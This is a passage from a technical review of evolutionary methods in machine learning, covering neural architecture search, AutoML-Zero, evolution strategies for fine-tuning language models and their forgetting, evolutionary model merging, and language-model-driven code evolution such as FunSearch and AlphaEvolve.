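The design branch has the longest record. The earliest milestone in the survey is NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. Many earlier methods fixed a network's shape and evolved only the weights, but NEAT evolves both. It starts with networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Some mutations add a connection, and others split a connection by inserting a new unit. Networks grow only as far as growth improves their scores.

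Growing the networks creates two problems. Crossover makes little sense between networks of different shapes, so NEAT gives each new connection a serial number when it first appears, which lets the program line up the parts that two parents share from a common ancestor. A new unit also tends to lower a network's score until its weights have adjusted, so NEAT groups similar networks into species that compete mainly among themselves, which gives a new structure time to prove useful.

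As networks grew to millions of weights, researchers divided the work. Gradients set the weights, and an outer search chose the architecture, so scoring one candidate meant training a whole network. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, compared three ways of running that outer search:

- Evolution kept a population of 100 architectures. In each cycle it drew 25 at random, copied the best, rerouted one connection or replaced one operation in the copy, and trained it.
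- Reinforcement learning used a second neural network to propose architectures, with their accuracy as its reward.
- Random search drew every architecture independently.

The evolutionary version removed the oldest architecture in each cycle, where common practice was to remove the worst. Training is noisy, so a mediocre architecture sometimes scores well by luck, and it can keep reproducing for the whole experiment if only low scorers are removed. Removal by age means that an architecture survives only through its copies, each of which has to train well again.

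Each experiment trained 20,000 small networks, which took 450 graphics processors about seven days. The researchers ran each method five times. Evolution was ahead early on and reached half of the eventual improvement in roughly half the time. By the end, evolution and reinforcement learning had both done better than random search and had found equally accurate networks, though the evolved ones needed less computation to run.

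AmoebaNet-A, the best evolved design, was the first evolved image classifier to surpass human designs. On ImageNet, a standard test of photo recognition, it was right 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 81.5 per cent for the best human design in the comparison and 82.7 per cent for the best design found by reinforcement learning. An enlarged version with 469 million weights reached 83.9 per cent, a record at the time. But people had done much of the design in advance. They fixed the overall structure as a stack of repeated blocks, and the search determined only how to combine standard operations from a short list inside two kinds of block.

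### The random-search objection

If people have already filled the search space with good designs, almost any search will find one. Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested this suspicion in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. They drew architectures at random and stopped training the unpromising ones early, so that the same computing budget covered many more candidates. The resulting architecture had a test error of 2.85 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled photographs, compared with a published 2.89 per cent for ENAS, a leading search method based on reinforcement learning. The two methods were also almost level on a language benchmark.

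A version of random search in which all the candidates shared one set of weights set a record on the language benchmark, but DARTS, a gradient-based method, still beat the simpler version. An earlier paper, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), also reported that reinforcement learning did more than 1 per cent better than random search on CIFAR-10, in the same search space that Real and colleagues later used for evolution.

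Li and Talwalkar criticise the comparison by Real and colleagues because its random search trained every candidate in full. The criticism is fair, but it does not show that evolution would do worse than random search in a better-designed comparison, since evolution can also stop bad candidates early. The objection applies to architecture search in general, including non-evolutionary methods such as ENAS and DARTS, and it means that a good final network is weak evidence for the method that found it. Li and Talwalkar also examined twelve recent conference papers on new search methods and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

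### AutoML-Zero

One answer to the objection was to search a space in which good solutions are rare. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gave the search no layers, gradients or neural networks to build on. Each candidate was a short program with three parts: *Setup* prepares the memory, *Predict* reads an example and gives an answer, and *Learn* uses the right answer to change the memory. The programs could use 65 operations of the kind taught in school before calculus, such as addition, sines and the multiplication of vectors.

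To score a candidate, the system ran Setup once, alternated between Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then ran Predict alone on new examples. The system again used the evolutionary loop that removes the oldest candidate. Each mutation inserted or deleted an instruction, changed one part of an instruction, or scrambled a whole routine.

The smallest useful Learn routine shows how hard this is. In the network with one weight of 4, an input of 2 and a right answer of 10, Predict multiplies 4 by 2 and gives 8. Learn then needs four instructions to subtract 8 from 10 to get 2, multiply by a learning rate of 0.1 to get 0.2, multiply by the input to get 0.4, and add that to the weight. The new weight is 4.4, the same result the derivative gave in the earlier calculation, although the list of operations doesn't include derivatives. Even with the number of instructions fixed in advance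 and only the necessary operations allowed, about one random program in ten million learned such linear tasks acceptably. Evolution was five times more efficient than random search on this problem, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. For tasks that needed a non-linear network, random search found nothing.

Real and colleagues then used small neural networks with random weights to generate the right answers, and tested whether evolution could find a program that learned to imitate these networks. When the search used only one such task, it produced a program that already contained the weights and so had nothing to learn. With 100 tasks that had different weights, hard-coding them no longer worked, and the search produced a two-layer network trained by backpropagation. However, the researchers had allowed only the operations that such a network needs for this experiment, so "from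 scratch" overstates the result.

The main experiment removed most of that help. The programs started empty, Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations, and the tasks were to tell two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs apart. In 13 of 20 runs the evolved algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes held back from the search. The researchers gave two baselines as much computation for tuning as the evolved algorithm had taken to find and tune, then compared all three on unseen full-size images:

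| Algorithm | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best evolved algorithm | 84.06% |
| Two-layer neural network | 82.22% |
| Logistic regression, a linear method | 77.65% |

The winning algorithm contained several existing techniques. It added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, scaled its gradients to a standard length, and made predictions with the sum of all its past weights. It also beat both baselines on three other image datasets. In a further experiment that started from a working network, evolution made changes that suited the difficulty imposed. For example, when training time was very short, it produced a learning rate that shrinks during training in all 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 when there was plenty of time.

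The search ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days, equivalent to about 137 years on one core. If each core sustained the stated speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, the search went through roughly 9 to 43 trillion programs. The result was less than two percentage points better than a very simple network, and the search space could not express convolution, an operation essential to the best image classifiers of the day. People also had to repair some evolved programs. Some set the learning rate to the length of a certain vector, which happened to work well on the search tasks but would have been wrong elsewhere.

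### Evolving learning algorithms since AutoML-Zero

Random edits don't work for longer programs because almost all of them break something. *RecRSI* (2026) traces work from AutoML-Zero to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use a language model to write candidate programs. Researchers have since applied such systems to learning algorithms.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) evolved the rule a reinforcement-learning agent uses to update its weights from experience. They banned the standard mechanisms, including learning to estimate future reward, to see whether something different would emerge. Scoring one candidate took 25 training runs, five on each of five simulated control tasks. A generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors, so a ten-generation run took more than twelve days.

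The two best algorithms learn a model of the environment and plan a few steps ahead in it. The researchers tested them against four established methods on ten tasks, five of them new. At least one of the two had the highest average score on three tasks and tied for it on two, and an established method won the other five. On the new tasks, the evolved algorithms won one, tied one and lost three. The win was in Swimmer, where a simulated body has to move forward through fluid. The better evolved algorithm scored 248 there, and the best established one scored 95. In Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, the better evolved algorithm scored 1,604 against 4,595.

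These are respectable results for algorithms that lacked the usual tools. They are also best-case figures, because the researchers tuned the evolved algorithms after the search and reported each run's peak performance, and performance often fell again before training ended. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms recombine known mechanisms. The results also depended heavily on the choice of language model. Searches with GPT-5.2 ended with fitness scores of 0.65 to 0.69, while those with Claude 4.5 Opus reached only 0.37 to 0.47 and produced no competitive algorithms.

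In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. One of these algorithms, counterfactual regret minimisation, plays a game against itself many times, records how much better each untried action would have done (its "regret"), and shifts towards the actions with high regret. The fitness function was *exploitability*, the average amount players could gain by switching to the best possible reply. Exploitability is zero for a perfect strategy.

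AlphaEvolve scored its candidates on four small games. The resulting algorithm was among the top three on all 18 games in the full test, 14 of which were not used in the search, and had the lowest exploitability on 15 of them. Li and colleagues then removed its parts one at a time. Removing the component that tracks how much the regrets fluctuate typically made exploitability about seven times worse on the games used in the search but only 7 per cent worse on the others, so its benefit was mostly specific to the search games. A version that people simplified to three core ideas did about a quarter better than the original on the unseen games. One of those ideas is to leave the first 500 rounds out of the average strategy, and the tests ran for 1,000 rounds, so its benefit may also depend partly on the length of the test.

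Yu and colleagues let coding agents rewrite whole software projects in which a neural network steers an optimiser. Over 100 rounds, starting from a deliberately naive template, the agents produced versions that beat the best human-made ones on three classes of problem. The "performance leap" of 104 to 122 per cent is ambiguous. Scores run from 0 to 1, so they could have more than doubled only if the human-made versions scored below 0.5. The figures may instead mean that the new scores were 1.04 to 1.22 times those of the human-made versions.

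The random-search objection has also returned. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares purpose-built systems for evolving code with two simpler methods. One samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The other samples a batch, runs it, and includes some of the programs that worked in the prompt for the next batch, which is a rudimentary form of evolution. In every setting, at least one of the two matched or beat the purpose-built system on the same budget, probably because language models have made good candidates common again. Random search was useless in AutoML-Zero's search space because nearly every program was worthless, but a program from a capable language model usually runs and often works.

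### How well the survey holds up

Poyatos and colleagues looked for work that used evolution to select or construct algorithms for open-world systems and found none. Their account of algorithm construction suggests that this is because building an algorithm from scratch requires a fitness function, which in turn requires good data on the task, and an open-world system lacks such data when a new task appears. Most of the open-world milestones they list, such as POET, belong to the enrichment branch. POET generates new environments along with agents to solve them.

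Work from 2026 has narrowed this gap but not closed it. Researchers now test evolved algorithms on tasks outside the search, and some succeed. But the new tasks, such as poker with an extra player or another simulated body to control, are closely related to the old ones. Yu and colleagues go furthest, since their agents can transfer a design from one class of optimisation problem to another. Even so, their score compares each result with the best possible value for that problem, which must be known beforehand.

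A second gap is that most of the milestones handle a single task. An algorithm that has to do well on five control tasks or four games is an advance on one designed for a single data set. But people apply it to each task separately and get a separate network or strategy each time, so the general algorithm still doesn't produce a general-purpose system. Evolution gets closer to producing one when it starts from a large model that already handles many tasks. The survey mentions this only briefly because model merging was then very new.

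The survey's treatment of safety is thin. Poyatos and colleagues expect safety and trustworthiness to matter more, and propose handling them with multi-objective search, which looks for the best compromises between several scores. Their examples are explainability, resistance to inputs designed to fool the model, and sound behaviour on unfamiliar data. This assumes that each of these can be measured reliably. Otherwise evolution could adapt to a flawed safety score, as the poker algorithm adapted to its four games. The survey also barely discusses whether a system that passed its safety tests would still pass them after further evolution. The three 2026 projects on learning algorithms do not help with these problems, because they selected candidates for performance alone.

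## Can evolution train and combine large models?

Evolution can now adjust every weight of a language model with billions of weights, and it can combine several trained models into one. Researchers disagree about how well evolution compares with reinforcement learning, and whether a model that learns a new skill through evolution loses some of its old ones.

### One step of the update

Evolution strategies (ES) keep one current set of weights and use a population only to find out which way to move it. In the version that Qiu and colleagues apply to language models, each round has four steps:

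1. Copy the model several times and add different random noise to the weights of each copy.
2. Give every copy the same questions and score its answers.
3. Standardise the rewards by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, so that above-average copies get positive numbers and below-average copies get negative ones.
4. Move the current weights according to this formula:

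new weights = old weights + α × the average of (standardised reward × noise)

The learning rate, α, sets the size of the step. For example, a model might have two weights, both 0, and three copies with the noises (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). If their rewards are 1, 2 and 3, the average reward is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.816, so the standardised rewards are about −1.225, 0 and 1.225. Multiplying each noise by its standardised reward gives (−1.225, 0), (0, 0) and (−1.225, 1.225), which average to about (−0.816, 0.408). With α = 0.1, the new weights are about (−0.082, 0.041).

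The first weight fell because the worst copy had raised it and the best copy had lowered it. Bad copies are therefore as informative as good ones, since the update subtracts their noise. In a real model the noise is much smaller. Qiu and colleagues multiply it by 0.001 before adding it to a copy.

The program does not have to store thirty full copies of a large model, which would take up far too much memory. A computer generates "random" noise from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same noise. The program can therefore add the noise to the model layer by layer, score the result, then regenerate the noise and subtract it. Training this way takes little more memory than running the model, whereas backpropagation has to keep a lot of intermediate data.

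### The Countdown results

The usual alternative is GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Backpropagation then changes the weights to make the better answers more likely. ES tries out different models instead of different answers from one model.

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with reinforcement learning mainly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 4, 5 and 10 can reach 30 with 4 × 5 + 10. They trained seven models on 200 puzzles and tested them on 2,000 others. ES used a population of 30 and the same settings for every model, and the total number of answers scored was the same for each reinforcement-learning method as for ES. Besides GRPO, they tested PPO, an older method that trains a second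 network to predict rewards, and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that averages differently. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved.

| Model and number of weights | Before training | PPO | GRPO, first software | GRPO, second software | Dr. GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
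| Qwen 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

ES did best on all seven models, beating the best reinforcement-learning result by 0.9 to 16.7 points. GRPO's score also depended heavily on the software. On the smallest Qwen model, it solved 0.5 per cent of the puzzles with one implementation and 13.0 per cent with another. Qiu and colleagues searched for good settings for the first implementation on each model but, according to their appendix, used standard settings for mathematics with the second. More tuning might have narrowed ES's lead further.

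ES and reinforcement learning performed about equally well in mathematics. ES raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on a standard set of 500 problems from 53.0 per cent to between 76.6 and 80.6, depending on the saved version. Three published models trained with reinforcement learning scored between 78.0 and 80.6. ES also took a 3-billion-weight model from 2.5 to 69.5 per cent on Sudoku, and a 14-billion-weight model from 0.2 to 29.5 per cent on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. These last two results show that ES works on other tasks, but they compare it only with the original models, not with reinforcement learning.

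A population of 30 is very small compared with the 10,000 or more that earlier researchers had used for networks with at most a few million weights. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that larger models need smaller populations. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the reward by 0.035 in a model with half a billion weights, but by only 0.003 in one with 3 billion. They suggest that a larger pre-trained model has more small groups of weights that could be changed to improve it, so random noise is more likely to change one. Part of the effect may be because the larger model was already scoring about 0.9 out of 1, which left less room for a difference.

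### What the model forgets

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (January 2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qiu's own ES program. They trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. They describe ES as within three or four points of GRPO, which is roughly true except for the Llama model on Countdown, where ES reached 15.2 per cent and GRPO 37.6.

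They also tested whether training on Countdown damaged an older skill. They used HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. ES had almost reached its best Countdown score after about 200 rounds. Further training barely improved that score, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its best level. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO. This is worrying for anyone who wants a model to keep learning after release, although the result comes from one model, one new task and one old skill.

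In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (April 2026), Hoy, Wang and Pan tested more tasks by training a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and yes-or-no reading questions. When each task had its own copy of the model, 300 rounds of ES beat GRPO on all four tasks, and 100 rounds beat it on three. However, ES used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 rounds and 11 times as much for 300.

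They then trained one model on the four tasks in turn. With 300 rounds per task, ES clearly damaged the skills it had taught earlier, so they cut ES to 100 rounds per task. Even then, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while under GRPO it rose by 0.8 points. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answers, the score rose by 2.2 points under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO.

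Hoy and colleagues describe ES with 100 rounds as comparatively stable, but in their own replication on a 3-billion-weight Llama model, the Countdown score fell from 37.4 per cent after ES training to 20.3 by the end of the next three tasks. Under GRPO, it rose from 37.8 to 40.3 over the same tasks. This was a single run, but the drop under ES was much larger than the one on MMLU.

### Why ES moves the weights so far

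Hoy and colleagues also measured how far each method moved the model's weights, calculating the distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. After training on Countdown, the distance was 1.00 for GRPO and 87.28 for ES.

Their explanation is that ES mostly wanders at random. Suppose the noise had no effect on the rewards, so that one copy scored higher than another only by luck. Each round would still move every weight by α times an average of random numbers. With a population of N, the squared movement of one weight averages α²/N, so for a model with d weights the total is α²d/N. Random steps neither build on each other nor reliably cancel, so over T rounds the squared distances add up:

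squared drift ≈ α² × d × T / N

In this experiment α was 0.00075, d was about 4 billion, T was 100 and N was 30. The formula therefore predicts a squared drift of about 7,540, or a distance of about 87, which is almost exactly the measured distance. After all four tasks, or 400 rounds, it predicts 174, and the measured distance was 173. Because the formula assumes that the model learns nothing and still predicts the distance to within 1 per cent, the useful part of the movement must be tiny compared with the drift.

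The model still works after moving so far because most directions hardly affect its performance on a given task. Random noise of this kind has a length of about √d in d dimensions, so each copy in the experiment was about 63,400 × 0.0015, or 95, away from the current model. That is almost a hundred times as far as GRPO moved in all of its Countdown training. If most directions mattered, every copy would have produced nonsense and the rewards would have been useless.

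Two other experiments support this. Hoy and colleagues blended the final ES and GRPO models in various proportions, and the blends worked about as well as the originals, although the two methods had moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. Ba and colleagues reset the smallest weight changes in ES-trained models to zero, and could undo most of the changes before accuracy on the trained task fell noticeably.

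But a direction that makes no difference to Countdown may matter for chemistry or history, and a Countdown reward does not penalize movement in that direction. Hoy and colleagues argue that random movement starts to harm general abilities once it goes beyond a certain distance. This fits the greater damage they saw with 300 rounds. The formula suggests that stopping earlier, taking smaller steps or using a larger population would reduce the drift. Each has a drawback. Quadrupling the population, for example, only halves the drift and makes each round take four times as much computation.

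### Why the studies disagree

The two studies disagree partly about how well GRPO performs. On Countdown, the smallest Llama model scored nearly the same with ES in both, 16.8 per cent for Qiu and colleagues and 15.2 for Abdi and colleagues. With GRPO, it scored 14.9 per cent in the first study and 37.6 in the second. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in software, settings or evaluation may be responsible. They also reported the highest accuracy during training, while Qiu and colleagues reported the accuracy at the end.

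The studies also differed in how much computation they gave each method. Hoy and colleagues estimate that GRPO uses four times as much computation per answer as ES, because GRPO also runs a backward pass and a second copy of the model. By that estimate, Qiu and colleagues gave ES about a quarter of GRPO's computation by equalising the number of answers, while Hoy and colleagues gave ES several times as much computation as GRPO. This makes Qiu's result more impressive and Hoy's less so.

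Ba and colleagues gave ES and GRPO equal computation and reached a much more favourable conclusion about forgetting under ES. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on five other kinds of task. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, but average accuracy on the five tasks changed by only −0.5 to +1.5 points. GRPO improved it by 0.7 to 2.3 points, so GRPO still did better when the model had only one try at each question.

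They think that Abdi's model overfitted its small training set of 200 examples. This is plausible, and it could also apply to Hoy's experiments, which used 200 examples per task. But overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because GRPO trained on the same examples and forgot little. Perhaps a small training set does harm mainly when combined with many rounds of random drift. An experiment that changed only the number of examples would help settle this.

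Which method appears to forget also depends on which old skill is tested. In the main experiment by Hoy and colleagues, IFEval results alone would suggest that GRPO is the method that forgets. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues had found in a small experiment on concise answers that ES changed the model's outputs less than GRPO did. But when Hoy and colleagues trained on a sequence of tasks, ES affected performance on the tasks not being trained at the time more than GRPO did.

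### One try or many

ES looks better if the model may answer each question several times. Ba and colleagues measured how often at least one of 32 answers was right. These are their averages over six tasks for a 3-billion-weight Llama model:

| | One try | At least one right in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| ES | 45.9% | 80.4% |

GRPO makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that already worked. This helps on the first try, but it then rarely produces unusual solutions, some of which would have solved problems that the common ones do not. According to Ba and colleagues, *Beyond the Best Guess* found a similar pattern in experiments that included models with up to 32 billion weights.

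Ba and colleagues attribute the advantage of ES to the variety in its population. Suppose two copies solve a problem with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If each tries once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84. A single model with the same average probability, 0.5, has only a 0.75 chance of succeeding at least once in two tries. However, the developer keeps one model, not the whole population, so the variety has to carry over into the final weights. Ba and colleagues prove that this can happen under certain conditions, and their experiments suggest that it often does.

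This matters most where a program can check the answers, as with code that has to pass tests. For a chatbot that gives each user one answer, GRPO's advantage on the first try matters more. Qiu and colleagues have since proposed using ES to explore and reinforcement learning to exploit what it finds. Ba and colleagues tried this by giving each method half of the training. On hard mathematics problems, ES followed by GRPO kept most of GRPO's gain on the first try and had the best average score over 32 tries. On the Llama model above, the same combination scored 76.5 per cent over 32 tries, worse than either method alone.

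### Cheaper noise

Large populations are slow because each copy needs its own noise for every weight. A single matrix in a language model may have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. The chip has to generate or fetch that many random numbers for each copy, and it does little arithmetic with each one. Modern AI chips do arithmetic much faster than they can move data, so here they spend most of their time waiting for data.

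Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solved this problem with a method called EGGROLL. In its simplest form, it draws one random column and one random row and multiplies them to fill the noise matrix. For a two-by-two matrix, the column (1, 2) and the row (3, −1) produce the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). The large matrix then needs only 8,192 random numbers per copy, about 2,000 times fewer. The chip can multiply the inputs by the shared weights for the whole population at once and then add a small correction for each copy, without building the noise matrix.

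Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one, because all its rows are multiples of a single row. This severely restricts the noise in any one copy, but not the average over many copies, since each copy has a different row and column. Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL trains billion-weight models about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES when the population is large, reaching up to 91 per cent of the speed at which the chip can run the model without training it.

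The extra speed made it possible to train a language model from scratch without gradients. The model predicts text one character at a time and has six layers with a width of 256. Its weights are all 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values, so ordinary gradient methods do not suit it. Population sizes ranged from 2 to 1,048,576. The best result was an error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer (the usual design for language models) trained by backpropagation.

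This was a real advance for evolution, but the comparison provides little evidence about which method is better. The two networks had different designs, and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, whereas developers normally use more effective variants such as Adam. Neither model was good. An error of 3.40 bits means the model was about as uncertain of the next character as if it were choosing among ten or eleven equally likely ones.

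In *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (September 2026), Kaya and Hashemi compared the restricted noise with full noise. The restricted noise makes the estimated direction slightly less accurate, but for a matrix of width 4,096 it adds only 0.098 per cent to the variance. It can also make the average update point in a slightly wrong direction, however large the population. They constructed a small example in which this pushes the weights away from the best solution. The distortion disappears if the reward is a quadratic function of the weights, and it shrinks when the noise is small, so it may seldom matter in practice.

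LOO-ROLL is a faster version of EGGROLL. EGGROLL tests each noise twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted, to cancel out anything that affects both scores equally. LOO-ROLL tests it once and compares the reward with the average of all the other copies. For example, if three copies earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the other copies average 2.5, 2 and 1.5, so the differences are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The time saved can be used for more copies or more rounds. Given the same training time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 experiments on models with up to 14 billion weights, and significantly worse in none. With the largest of these models, it scored 7.9 points higher than EGGROLL on GSM8K and 8.1 points higher on a harder set of mathematics problems. These comparisons do not show whether LOO-ROLL beats GRPO.

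### Evolving a merger

Evolution can also create a new model through *model merging*, which combines the weights or layers of existing models without working out new values for billions of weights. Developers have usually fine-tuned these models from the same base. Suppose two weights in the base model are (4, 4). Fine-tuning one copy for mathematics changes them to (6, 4), and fine-tuning another for Japanese changes them to (4, 5). Adding both changes to the base gives (6, 5), and the merged model may have both skills.

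In a real model the changes overlap and often conflict, so someone has to decide how much of each parent to use in each layer. People used to do this largely by intuition and trial and error. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI instead used two kinds of evolutionary search in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025.

One search evolves the mixing weights, the numbers that set how strongly each parent contributes to each layer. There are few enough for CMA-ES, which becomes impractical beyond a few thousand parameters. The other search keeps the parents' weights unchanged and evolves the order of the layers. Data might pass through the early layers of one model and then switch to the later layers of another, and the search can skip or repeat layers. Because a layer normally receives its input from its own model, the search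 also evolves numbers that rescale the signal at each switch.

Akiba and colleagues merged a Japanese model with two English-language mathematics models, each with about 7 billion weights. They scored the candidates on one set of mathematics problems in Japanese and tested the best ones on another. The three parents solved 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 per cent of the test problems. Evolving the proportions in which the parents' weights were mixed produced a model that solved 52.0 per cent. Evolving the order of layers taken from two of the parents produced one that solved 36.4 per cent. Applying the layer search to the first merged model raised its score to 55.2 per cent.

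The merged model did much better than any parent because the task needed two skills and no parent had both. Mixing weights worked better than reordering layers, probably because all three parents came from the same base model and their weights still corresponded. The method's main limitation is its dependence on such parents, since evolution found a good combination of abilities that gradient-based training had already produced. Akiba and colleagues also noted that the merged models sometimes gave incoherent answers.

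Later work relaxes some of these limits. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025), João Abrantes, Robert Lange and Yujin Tang evolve the points where the weights are divided, instead of fixing them in advance. Their method also keeps a varied population and pairs models with complementary strengths. Starting only from random weights, it evolved networks that recognise handwritten digits, and it also merged specialised language and image models. Digit recognition is one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, though, and evolving a language model by merging alone would be far harder.

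### How far this is from pre-training

Nobody has come close to pre-training a leading model by evolution. The language model that Sarkar and colleagues evolved from scratch probably has a few million weights, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. The larger models that researchers have trained with evolution strategies, including those with 32 billion weights, had all gone through ordinary pre-training first.

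Better hardware would help, but evolution also gets much less information from each piece of text. Backpropagation uses the error on every next word, whereas ES reduces a copy's performance on the whole batch to one number. This matters little in Countdown, where the only reward comes at the end, but when training on text it discards most of the useful information.

By Kaya and Hashemi's analysis, when ES estimates the gradient for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from one noisy copy, the expected squared error is about 17 million times the gradient's squared length. Averaging over more copies reduces this error in proportion, so it would take about 17 million copies to bring it down to the gradient's squared length. Sarkar and colleagues' noise, which requires less computation, adds 0.098 per cent to the error, and this is negligible only because ordinary ES is already so inaccurate.

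Fine-tuning needs only 30 copies because a pre-trained model is already close to a solution, and most of the error falls in directions that hardly affect the task. A model with random weights starts further from a solution, and Sarkar and colleagues found that pre-training needs large populations. They used a million copies to train a tiny network, and nobody has shown how that number would grow for a large one.

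Evolution has better prospects in networks that backpropagation cannot train directly. Patankar and Gowda (2026), in *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, used EGGROLL to train a network whose units either fire or stay silent, so their output has no useful derivative. The network recognised 79 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with 94 per cent using a gradient method that replaces the missing derivative with an approximation. Patankar and Gowda attribute the gap to their limited computing resources, which allowed only 100 rounds of evolution.

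## What changes when a language model writes the variations?

Evolution also suits computer programs, which have no useful derivative, but only if a fair share of the mutated programs still run. Language models trained on code can write mutations that meet this condition, and researchers have used them to evolve programs hundreds of lines long.

### Why random edits break programs

Changing one character of a program usually breaks it, whereas flipping a bit in a string like 110011 always gives another valid string. If "total / count" becomes "totbl / count", the program stops because nothing called "totbl" exists. Edits that follow the language's grammar are safer, but replacing the division with a multiplication would still make almost every answer wrong.

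Many repairs also need several edits at once. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested such repairs on a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs (four wrong variable names and a wrong divisor) and counted how often one mutation fixed them all. The success rate of conventional mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 trials fixed all five. A language model with 300 million weights could fix all five in one step.

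That model was a *diff model*. Programmers record each change to their code, or "diff", with a short message describing it. The model learned from many such records to predict the diff, given the old code and the message. An evolutionary search can therefore give it a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function" and get back the kind of edit a person might make.

Such models still make mistakes. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that 38 per cent of the programs a much newer model wrote for a data-transfer problem returned an error.

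### From walking robots to FunSearch

In the main experiment by Lehman and colleagues, each program described a two-dimensional robot made of masses and springs, and its score was the distance the robot travelled in a simulator. The search used MAP-Elites, which archived the robots by height, width and mass in a grid of 1,728 cells and kept only the best robot in each cell. A tall, slow robot could survive because it did not compete with short, fast ones. Each run started from one crude hand-written program and tested about a million variants, and most runs filled nearly the whole grid. The diff model's training data contained no such robots.

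Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied the idea to mathematics by pairing a pretrained language model with a systematic evaluator (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line. FunSearch evolved single Python functions of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from the model, and did no better with larger models.

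FunSearch evolved programs that build mathematical objects instead of the objects themselves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the advantage using networks of 50 points. A search that edits the network directly, adding or removing one link at a time, easily gets stuck at a messy local optimum. The best networks are often highly regular, so a short program can describe them, and a search among short programs is more likely to find them.

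### One round of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can evolve whole files of code in any programming language. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five parts:

1. *The program.* The user supplies a complete but possibly crude program, marks the blocks that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores.
2. *The prompt.* The system picks a parent program from its database and puts it in a prompt with other successful programs, their scores and any advice from the user.
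3. *The change.* A language model replies with passages to find in the parent and the text to replace them with. The original version used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for quantity and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, for occasional better ideas.
4. *The evaluator.* The system makes the replacements and runs the new program. Easy tests come first, so that bad programs fail cheaply.
5. *The database.* The new program and its scores go into an archive, from which later prompts draw.

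In one illustration, the parent is an image classifier that scores 86.2 per cent. The language model increases the number of network blocks from three to six and switches to a different version of the Adam optimiser. A random mutation would be very unlikely to make both changes correctly. Because the prompt contains several earlier programs, the language model can also combine their ideas, as crossover does in older methods.

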